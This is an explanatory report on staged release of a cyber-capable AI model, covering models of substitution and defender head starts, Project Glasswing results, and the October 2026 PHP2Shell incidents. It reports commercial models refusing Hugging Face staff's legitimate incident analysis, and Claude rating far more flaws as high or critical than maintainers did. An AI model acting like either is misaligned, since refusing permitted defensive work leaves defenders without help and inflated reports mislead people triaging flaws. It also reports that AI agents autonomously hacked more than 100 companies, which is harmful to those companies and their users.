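Restriction leaves sophisticated adversaries with more access than defenders if, and only if, the adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. Commey also discounts the future at 35% a year, so access two years from now counts about half as much as access today. Under permanent restriction, adversaries therefore get 73% of the discounted access that immediate release would have given them, and defenders get 67%.

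The groups that gain most from a release are those least likely to have a substitute by that date. In the baseline, after one year of restriction, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Release at that point would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers would have had almost no chance without the release, so they would gain close to 100 points. A release can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak users while also giving access to the opportunistic attackers whom restriction had been most effective at stopping.

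Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λ = 1.5), release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release can help adversaries more even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do.

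Commey derives a threshold for publishing the weights instead of restricting them permanently. His simplified version of the model, in which harms and protections add up in proportion to capability, uses a quantity θ (theta). To get θ, suppose that sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, work out how much better restriction would then be than release, and divide by the total harm those adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Publishing is better once λ exceeds

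λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ),

where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.8, λ* is 1.4 a year. Restriction is then better if adversaries need more than about 8.6 months on average, and publishing is better if they need less. The threshold may not exist. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse and the permanence of open weights make restriction better however fast sophisticated adversaries are. If θ is negative, publishing is always better.

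When a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, restricting access takes tools away from defenders and leaves that state as capable as before. The policy can then be justified only by the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents. Anthropic's account of the June export order describes such a case.

### The chance of finishing in time

Early access creates an exclusive head start only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey gives the probability as

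*P* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

μ (mu) is the rate at which the selected defenders finish, so they need 1/μ years on average. λ (lambda) is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

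This example assumes an average substitute time of five months (λ = 2.4), which is within AISI's range for the open-weight lag in cyber, and a window of three months (τ = 0.25). *The Oracle's Gambit* cites figures showing that the software industry takes a mean of 63 days to fix a flaw. Defenders who need 63 days on average have μ = 365/63, or about 5.8, and their probability of success is 0.71 × 0.87, or about 0.62. Defenders who need a year on average have μ = 1, and their probability of success is 0.29 × 0.57, or about 0.17.

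| Defenders' average time | 1-month window | 3-month window | 6-month window | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 63 days | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 1 year | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Defenders who need two weeks gain almost nothing from extending the window beyond three months. If defenders need a year, their probability of success never exceeds 0.29, however long the window is, because adversaries usually find a substitute first. In a more extreme example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds with probability 0.11, and an unlimited one would do hardly any better.

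Money is usually better spent on speeding up defenders than on slowing down adversaries. In the three-month window, halving the slow group's average time to six months raises its chance of finishing in time from 0.17 to 0.30. Doubling the adversaries' average wait to ten months raises it only to 0.19, because most of these defenders would still be working when the window closed. If the window is short and the work is slow, paying for engineers, testing and installation may protect more people than paying for better security around the weights.

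Defenders also need a model that won't refuse their requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an autonomous agent's break-in to its systems. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models they tried first refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on their own machines. The case shows that a customer account can be useless during an emergency, and Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a vetted model of their own as a backup. Commey notes that nobody compared the two approaches under the same conditions, and a single case does not show how often refusals delay defenders.

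### Which policy wins depends on the ranges

Beating adversaries to a substitute is only part of the welfare comparison. Commey's full version of the model also counts opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wider access, the cost of delay and the permanence of published weights. It compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model;
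- a defender-first window, after which the developer publishes the weights with safeguards;
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, which sophisticated users can remove but casual ones may not;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

In Commey's baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The window is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

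He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and counted how often each policy won. He repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs.

| Policy | Share of wins, reference ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

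Controlled access won only 7.7% of the time with the narrower ranges, so its share more than quadruples from the narrowest ranges to the widest. These percentages are shares of the combinations that Commey chose to illustrate the model. He had no data to estimate how likely each combination was, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

The scans are more useful for finding which inputs matter. Controlled access performed best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Faster substitution by adversaries cut its share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Larger assumed benefits from wider access had a greater effect than substitution, cutting the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. Commey varied the size of those benefits but always ranked the policies in the same order, with the most open one bringing the most, so someone who doubts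 that order has little reason to accept the shares.

The scans also don't evaluate what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Commey's defender-first policy ends with publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic went on to sell a hosted model with safeguards. In his terms, both stages of Anthropic's release are controlled access.

### A race between patching and attacking

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Christoph Landolt and colleagues solve a game to calculate how long defenders should have exclusive access to a new model. The developer moves first and commits to a number of weeks of exclusive access. The defender and an attacker then compete for 48 weeks over one to three software flaws. Each takes one action a week, and for most actions, the chance of success depends on which model the player has.

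The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch at a steady pace over nine weeks. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also build an exploit from it. A week of attacks on one flaw does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of machines still unpatched.

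Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They work out the best moves in the last week for every possible state of the race, use these to calculate what each state is worth a week earlier, and continue back to the first week. They do this for every possible window, subtract a penalty for each week of delay, and choose the window with the highest total.

The success rates for each step explain much of the result. A step with a weekly chance *p* of success takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives an average time for each side. The table shows this calculation for one flaw, using the paper's rates and leaving out exploits built from patches.

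| Models in use | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attacker has Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from between one and two weeks to about three weeks. When only the defender switches, the defender ships first.

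In the full game, giving both sides each new model from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is mostly the negative of the damage it suffers, barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Keeping the attacker one generation behind instead raised the defender's welfare to −9.47 and lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Withholding the model from both sides would not give the defender this lead.

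The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to a shorter sequence of steps, but the paper's estimated success rates complicate that explanation. With GPT-4o, the defender ships first on average despite its longer sequence. The attacker overtakes because the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rises from 4% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises proportionally less, from 9% to 31%. The harm from equal access therefore depends on how much each new model improves attack and defence, and a model that mainly sped up patching could favour the defender.

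With Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it improves welfare by 3.48 and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds. Real programs contain many more than two flaws, but the game quickly becomes too large to solve as flaws are added.

The 168-day figure also depends on an assumed cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week of waiting costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and picked 0.05, at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. That value is a twentieth of the damage from one week of attacks on one unpatched flaw. A higher cost shortens the window. The calculation supports giving defenders some head start under the game's assumptions, but not 168 days over 60 or 250.

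### How much rests on the assumptions

The attacker in this game cannot get a substitute and has only the previous generation of model during the window, so Commey's rate of substitution, λ, is zero. Allowing for substitutes considerably reduces the value of the 168-day window. If they take five months on average to arrive, the probability that attackers still lack one at the end of the window is only about a third, and the expected exclusive period is about 102 days.

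Commey allows for substitutes but assumes they are equally likely to arrive in every week. That assumption may suit theft, which could succeed on any day, but it fits less well for training a rival model, which takes months. If the average wait is five months, a constant rate implies an 18% chance that a substitute arrives in the first month, whereas the open models in AISI's July comparison took four to seven months to catch up.

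The same assumption overstates slow defenders' chances. It gives a project that takes a year on average a 22% chance of finishing within three months, if adversaries don't interfere. A real project to replace control equipment goes through design, purchase, testing and installation in order, so it will almost never finish that early. If the work always takes exactly a year, its chance of success in a three-month window is zero, not the 17% the formula gives. Even with no closing date, it would beat the substitute only 9% of the time, compared with 29% under the formula. A job that always takes 63 days would succeed 66% of the time, slightly more often than the formula predicts.

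Commey also leaves out events that affect everyone at once, so his 0.62 does not mean that 62 of every 100 organisations would be protected. When somebody publishes a capable model, every attacker who can run it gets it on the same day. Among defenders who need 63 days on average, about a fifth would have finished if this happened two weeks into the window, and about three quarters if it happened after the window closed. An average success rate can hide the risk that most defenders fail together, which matters a great deal if they run connected power grids.

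The success rates in the game come from a language model. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate weekly rates from benchmark results and developers' documentation in each of five roles, including malware specialist and compliance officer. They then redrew the rates 150 times to reflect how much the estimates differed between roles. A head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the model being released.

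That test has two weaknesses. Five roles played by one model can share the same mistake, so their disagreement may be a poor measure of their error. The draws also treated the error in each rate as independent, so they rarely included cases where every attacking skill was overestimated at once. Field data on how long teams take to write and test patches would be particularly useful, because the defender's results in the game are most sensitive to those two rates.

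In the game, the defender can always see how far the attacker has got, but a real security team usually learns of an exploit when somebody uses it. Landolt and colleagues think this simplification gives the defender an unrealistic advantage but doesn't undermine the case for a head start. The game may still overstate the size of the benefit, because a defender who knows which flaw the attacker is about to exploit can use the better model to fix it. Without that knowledge, the defender may use the head start to fix the wrong flaws.

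The game also generously assumes that every machine has the patch within 63 days, the industry's average time to fix a flaw. Installation proceeds steadily, so the average machine gets the patch after about a month. Slower installation would leave more machines exposed to exploits built from the patch itself. In the game, attackers stop building these exploits if all machines update within about two weeks, so automatic updates could protect users as much as a longer window.

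Neither model includes leaks from the selected defenders. Commey's rule that rates add up gives a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose 200 organisations have early access and each has a 1% yearly chance of leaking it to an attacker. Together they add about 2 to λ, raising it from 2.4 to 4.4. The chance of success in a three-month window falls from 0.62 to 0.52 for defenders who need 63 days, and from 0.17 to 0.14 for those who need a year. The 1% is invented, and the developer can shut down a leaked account. Still, each additional organisation protects more software but adds a possible source of leaks, so it makes sense to admit first those whose repairs protect the most other people.

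Commey recommends tying the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and the number of important programs covered, instead of a date. That would stop a developer from counting months of privileged access as protection when nobody has installed anything. But his formula treats the defenders' speed as fixed, while the vendors studied by Arora and colleagues worked faster because a deadline was coming. Keeping the window open until the work is done removes that pressure and also rewards selected companies that prefer to keep a powerful model to themselves. A developer could avoid both problems by announcing a latest release date at the start and ending the window earlier if the defenders finish.

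## What happened when software defenders received a model first?

The defenders who received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. The largest participants disclosed many more flaws in their products than before, but the number that attackers exploited stayed about the same. Nobody yet knows whether the head start prevented any attacks. In October, tens of millions of web servers still had two critical flaws a week after the fix came out.

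### What the partners received

Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to build models with similar hacking skills soon, and it wanted the partners to find and fix flaws in important software first. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more others that got access.

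Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to support maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, often as volunteers, and who would have to deal with the model's findings. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which help open-source projects with security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

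When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it looked for those where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed, because finding them was no longer the hard part.

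### From 26,153 findings to a few hundred repairs

In their first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published these examples on May 22 but did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

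Anthropic gives fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the May figures for serious flaws beside later figures for flaws of every severity. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, went through the public ledger in which Anthropic lists its reports.

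| Step | High and critical flaws, May 22 | Flaws of all grades, early September |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags a flaw | 6,202 | 26,153 |
| A person checks it | 1,752 | Not in the ledger |
| The check confirms that the flaw is real | 1,587 | Not in the ledger |
| The check confirms that it is high or critical | 1,094 | Does not apply |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 | 2,545 |
| The maintainers fix it | 75 | 202 or 421 |
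| Users install the fix | Unknown | Unknown |

Some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a check, so not all of the 530 had gone through the steps above them.

Patch counts differ mainly because they cover different things. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog compared the 75 with all 23,019 findings of any severity, which gives a patch rate about 40 times lower. Most maintainers had not been told about those flaws, so they could not have fixed them. The 75 also excludes flaws that partners fixed in their own products, including 271 in Firefox.

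The two September counts of fixed flaws are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's ledger listed 202, while its dashboard showed 421. The ledger had received only two bulk updates and may have been out of date, but Garrity also found inconsistencies between the ledger's separate lists and suspected that nobody had reviewed them carefully. Maintainers had fixed about 8% of the reported flaws by the lower count and 17% by the higher one. Garrity's own figure of 0.8% is the lower count divided by everything the model had flagged, including false alarms.

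Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get, some projects had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason explained less by September, because at least 1,484 reports of all grades had gone out by May 22. Even if all 421 fixes and all 247 withdrawn or duplicate reports in the ledger came from that group, more than 800 would have been open for over 90 days. Unannounced fixes may account for some of these, but overload probably explains more. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

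Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong or minor. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate reports than fixed flaws. That comparison is too harsh, because the 247 withdrawn and duplicate reports are about 10% of all those sent, roughly what a 90% success rate would produce. The proportion could rise as maintainers answer the rest. Garrity has stronger evidence that Claude overrates severity. Among flaws that both sides had graded, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. An overloaded team that trusted Claude's grades would spend much of its time on less serious flaws.

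Delay also causes problems. In 18 cases, someone had already fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so a person had spent time checking a finding that no longer mattered. Anthropic had not yet reported more than 23,000 findings, and others, including attackers with a comparable model, could still find any real flaws among them.

### The model or the money

On June 8, Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic publicity move. He thought it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One reader replied that he could hardly know this without the data he wanted Anthropic to release.

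Anthropic had a good reason to hold back details, because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. For many flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash and that Anthropic had the finding when it claimed to. But a hash cannot show how serious a flaw is, so Schneier's complaint is still valid on that point.

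Three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the model's skill at building attacks separately from its skill at finding flaws. On a combined score from about fifteen tests, most of which involved building attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on such searches probably rose sharply too, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

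The best evidence for that possibility comes from curl, a data transfer program whose maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Curl is an extreme case because its code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mozilla's results suggest a bigger improvement, but nobody has published what each of its searches cost. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put the odds that people had exaggerated the model's capabilities at 50/50.

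Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That would be valuable when people's time is scarce, but Garrity's severity figures, published later, show that the model's judgement still needed much improvement.

Defenders outside the project could do a lot without Mythos. In three weeks, business customers used Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. They worked faster than the open-source projects mainly because they did not have to rely on volunteers and a disclosure process. If money and staff account for much of the project's success, a government can help a water company by providing both, without waiting for it to qualify for a restricted model.

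### A comparison with firms that could not join

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tries to separate the effect of access from everything else that changed in 2026. He counts the flaws made public in each firm's products each month from October 2025 to September 2026. The group with access consists of Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese technology firms, because Anthropic's terms barred them from access throughout.

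His method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. If something affected the whole industry equally, it appears in both changes and drops out. For firm *i* in month *t*, with *N* published flaws, he estimates

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × accessᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

The term *α* accounts for lasting differences between firms, *δ* for whatever happened to all firms in a given month, and *ε* for the remaining variation. Access is 1 once a firm in the treated group has the model and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth that came with access. Mosk's estimate is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so these firms published about 120% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend. That is about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29.

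The increase included serious flaws, with high-impact ones rising about two and a half times. Flaws that can be recognised only by understanding the program's purpose rose nearly as much as those that an automatic test can confirm. A backlog of old, unpublished reports doesn't seem to explain the increase. Clearing one would have lengthened the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing the flaw, but that time fell from 75 days to 22.

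Several checks support the result. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the partners got the model, and the analysis shows no effect when the launch date is moved one year earlier. *β* stays between 0.691 and 0.872 when any single treated firm is left out. The firms' own security teams, who had the model, went from publishing about 4 to 32 finds a month per firm.

But the firms' own teams accounted for only a third to two fifths of the total increase, although their true share may be higher because firms do not always credit their own staff. Reports by outside researchers, who did not have Mythos, roughly tripled. The estimate must therefore include some effects of publicity, other AI tools and new people joining the search, unless all of these affected Chinese products in the same proportion.

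The Chinese firms may not be a good comparison for the firms that received the model. Two thirds of the Chinese group's flaws came from five firms, and the two with the most, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. The firms that received the model are far larger and sell operating systems, browsers and cloud services. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Those rules date from 2021, so they cannot by themselves explain a change in 2026, and Mosk found no sign that China tightened them. A comparison with only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms gives an increase of about 90%.

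Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, add almost no evidence. One version of the comparison included nine of them, with only ten flaws in total, and the estimate did not change.

A comparison with 26 large firms outside China avoids the legal differences, but it has to stop in May because some of those firms may have joined the June expansion. It shows an increase of about 40%, which is statistically significant on one standard test and just short of the usual threshold on another. The shorter period explains at least part of the gap between 40% and 120%, since the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months.

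The study provides good evidence that joining Project Glasswing led large software companies to publicly disclose more flaws. Members got a better model, free use of it and the attention of senior managers all at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. Anthropic also chose the members, so the result may not apply to a hospital or small utility without a security team to use the model.

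### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Twice as many published flaws could have led to more attacks, so Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the treated firms' flaws no later than a month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly relative to the large firms outside China, the only group with which he could compare it reliably.

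The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number exploited stays constant, even if no attacks were prevented. Before the launch, the 13 treated firms published an average of 29 flaws each per month, or about 377 in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these (1.7%) within three months. If the firms published 2.2 times as many flaws, or 829, and attackers again exploited 6.5, the share would drop to 0.8% only because the firms had added hundreds of flaws that attackers were not using.

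Mosk calls this dilution. The decline was concentrated in zero-days, flaws already under attack when they become public. Companies often learn of a zero-day by noticing an attack, whereas a model that reads code mostly finds flaws nobody has attacked yet. Adding many of these unattacked flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. If defenders had been finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually have fallen, but it had not.

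It may be too early to see such a fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The treated firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop could escape notice. The counts can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. Because there are so few treated firms, Mosk treats even the decline in the share as suggestive. When he compares the treated firms with Chinese ones, the decline is statistically significant after one month but not after three. When he compares them with the large firms outside China, it is significant after three months but not after one.

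Reassuringly, publishing hundreds of additional flaws a month did not produce a matching rise in attacks. A standard scoring system still rated the new flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the amount of public code demonstrating how to exploit flaws grew roughly in line with the number of flaws. Mosk thinks attacks did not keep pace because attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable targets. If he is right, this may not last, because AI agents that can carry out attacks would make time less of a limit.

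Project Glasswing also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Those who had specialised in the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. These researchers are paid for being the first to find a flaw, and the firms' own teams had become harder to beat. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies without access, although part of the decline in reports at firms with access could reflect a gradual shift that began in 2025.

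### October 2026

The number of published flaws kept growing. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Microsoft's July update fixed more than 600 flaws, a record according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Microsoft's October update fixed more than 1,400.

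October also brought so many serious incidents that some security specialists called it "Black October". The name spread on Reddit, where users listed newly published flaws together with actual break-ins. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions that a published flaw does not mean an attack has taken place. One item on the list, a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper, had run from April to July.

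The most widespread problem was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years, but had not thought it urgent and could not settle on a fix that would keep third-party extensions working.

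AI turned this neglected problem into an emergency. Sundararajan's *Black October* notes that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never managed to reproduce one. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models to show that the flaws were exploitable, as part of an OpenAI initiative called Patch the Planet, and Google's security company Wiz did the same with in-house models. Two groups had reached the same flaws within a few months without Mythos. A third party may have had them too, because Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the fix.

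The PHP Foundation had planned to give software distributors time to prepare before details of the flaws were published. But on October 20, the day it notified them, the details leaked and a working attack tool appeared online. The foundation released its fixes on October 21, a day early. Amazon could not tell how the earlier attacker had learned of the flaws, but it cannot have been from the notice to distributors, which went out three days after that attacker's attempts.

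On the day of the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not seen any exploitation, but the National Security Agency expected it. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* (2026) reports that both agencies told organisations to update at once or take affected systems offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same advice, and many organisations, including governments, took their websites down while they updated. By October 26, CISA had evidence that attackers were using both flaws.

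It is unclear how many real servers attackers took over. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but attempts on repaired servers fail. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* describes successful attacks only on decoys that researchers had made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks reported that a European government had fallen victim, then withdrew the claim because it could not link the break-in to PHP. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Information Age that he knew of no confirmed breaches but that companies usually discover them weeks or months later.

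AI's role in the month's other incidents varied. The table draws on the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* and, for the Binance theft, on Simon Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* (2026).

| Incident | What happened | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Attackers made millions of attempts, some of which succeeded on decoys | Researchers used AI to find the flaws |
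| Break-ins that Reuters reported on October 19 | One criminal hacked more than 100 companies | AI agents carried out the attacks on their own |
| Campaign that Microsoft reported on October 21 | One hacker targeted hundreds of organisations | An AI tool called ARTEX automated the attacks |
| Binance | Thieves took $6.3 billion in digital currency | Wilson mentions none |
| French supermarkets | Attackers struck refrigeration systems | Speculation, with no public confirmation |

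The two automated campaigns are the clearest evidence that AI increased the number of attacks. For the supermarkets, the security company Claroty showed that AI could help build working attacks on the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. The attackers could therefore have used AI, but Claroty's work doesn't prove that they did. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, whom Wilson quotes, said AI had not found new kinds of attack. He thinks its advantages are speed and persistence, which make it more dangerous to leave old, known flaws unrepaired.

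### Getting the fix onto the machine

The large vendors coped well with the extra flaws, at least those they made public. Mosk found no sign that they took longer to fix reported flaws, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users still passed on fixes after a median of one day. These measures cover only flaws that someone had fixed and published. The treated firms published about 470 additional flaws a month, while the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in its first month, so an unpublished backlog may have built up.

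Installation was much slower. Censys, a scanning company cited in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), saw administrators update about 4.3 million PHP services on October 22 and as many again the next day, after which the pace fell sharply. Nearly a week after the flaws became public, 11.2 million services were running a repaired version, 32.5 million were not, and another 60 million didn't reveal their version. The count of vulnerable services is probably too high, because some Linux suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number. Even so, tens of millions of services went without an urgent, free and widely publicised fix, and routine updates get much less attention. In the game from *The Oracle's Gambit*, every machine had the patch after nine weeks, which looks optimistic for PHP.

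Operators cannot shorten this dangerous wait by skipping tests, because an untested update may break a payment system or a hospital's records system. The PHP maintainers' two-year disagreement was about this kind of damage. Several measures can shorten the wait, each addressing a different cause of delay.

Paying maintainers speeds up the work needed before users can install a fix. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. During the emergency, volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý prepared fixes for older versions. Donations like those to Alpha-Omega can pay people to check reports and test fixes. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help open-source maintainers process and sort bug reports. People who find a flaw can also supply a fix along with the report, as the Patch the Planet team did for PHP. Many Glasswing partners now use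 Mythos to write patches, but someone who knows the program still has to review them.

With automatic updates, administrators don't each have to notice an announcement and act on it. Anthropic advised developers to make updates as easy as possible and to be more persistent with users who don't install them. A supplier can reduce the risk of a bad update by sending it to a small share of machines first and stopping if they fail. Staged automatic updates suit phones and browsers, but they help much less with a factory controller that must not restart during a shift, or with a copy of PHP inside another product that the owner may not know is there. For that reason, both American agencies told organisations to inventory everything that relies on PHP.

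Update systems cannot protect software if nobody has written a fix for it. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations were running versions without regular support. The maintainers made emergency repairs for some of these versions, back to 7.4, but not for 7.3 and older, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026). Owners of servers running the older versions had to move to a newer one, which can mean rewriting the website. An organisation has to plan and pay for that work long before an emergency, so replacing old systems is one of the slow preparations that should start on the basis of a forecast.

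Better-built software would leave people with fewer fixes to install. Anthropic suggests using its models to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common mistakes. Another approach is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Anthropic applied it to more than 100 open-source libraries in October and found flaws that trillions of test runs had missed. Sundararajan, who works on such proofs, warns that people must still judge whether the specification expresses what they want, and that a program can meet its specification and still be insecure in ways the specification does not cover.

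Operators also need protection for the days or years before a fix arrives. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that patching faster helps organisations only up to a point, in a podcast announced in Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (2026). The AI Security Institute recommends strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logs alongside regular updates. If a web server can reach only the database it needs, an attacker who takes over the server gains less. Logs matter because a fix closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who got in earlier, as may have happened to anyone attacked between October 17 and 21.

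Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer expects people to be able to patch every flaw and thinks they will need a different model of defence, according to the Center for AI Safety. During the October emergency, Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, advised security managers to ask their boards for help with the basics, and guessed that they would have to hold out for about 18 months. Both men work for companies that sell AI for cyber defence, and Sundararajan worries that such companies could profit from both attacks and defences. But much of what Clinton recommends requires no AI.

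A recovery plan is for when everything else fails. In October, officials advised operators to disconnect any server they could not update. This was easy to do for a museum's website and much harder for a hospital's appointment system. A hospital that has practised working on paper and restoring its records from a separate backup can disconnect the system within hours. Without that practice, its managers have to choose between leaving the system exposed and turning patients away.

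## What can be done in time against biological misuse?

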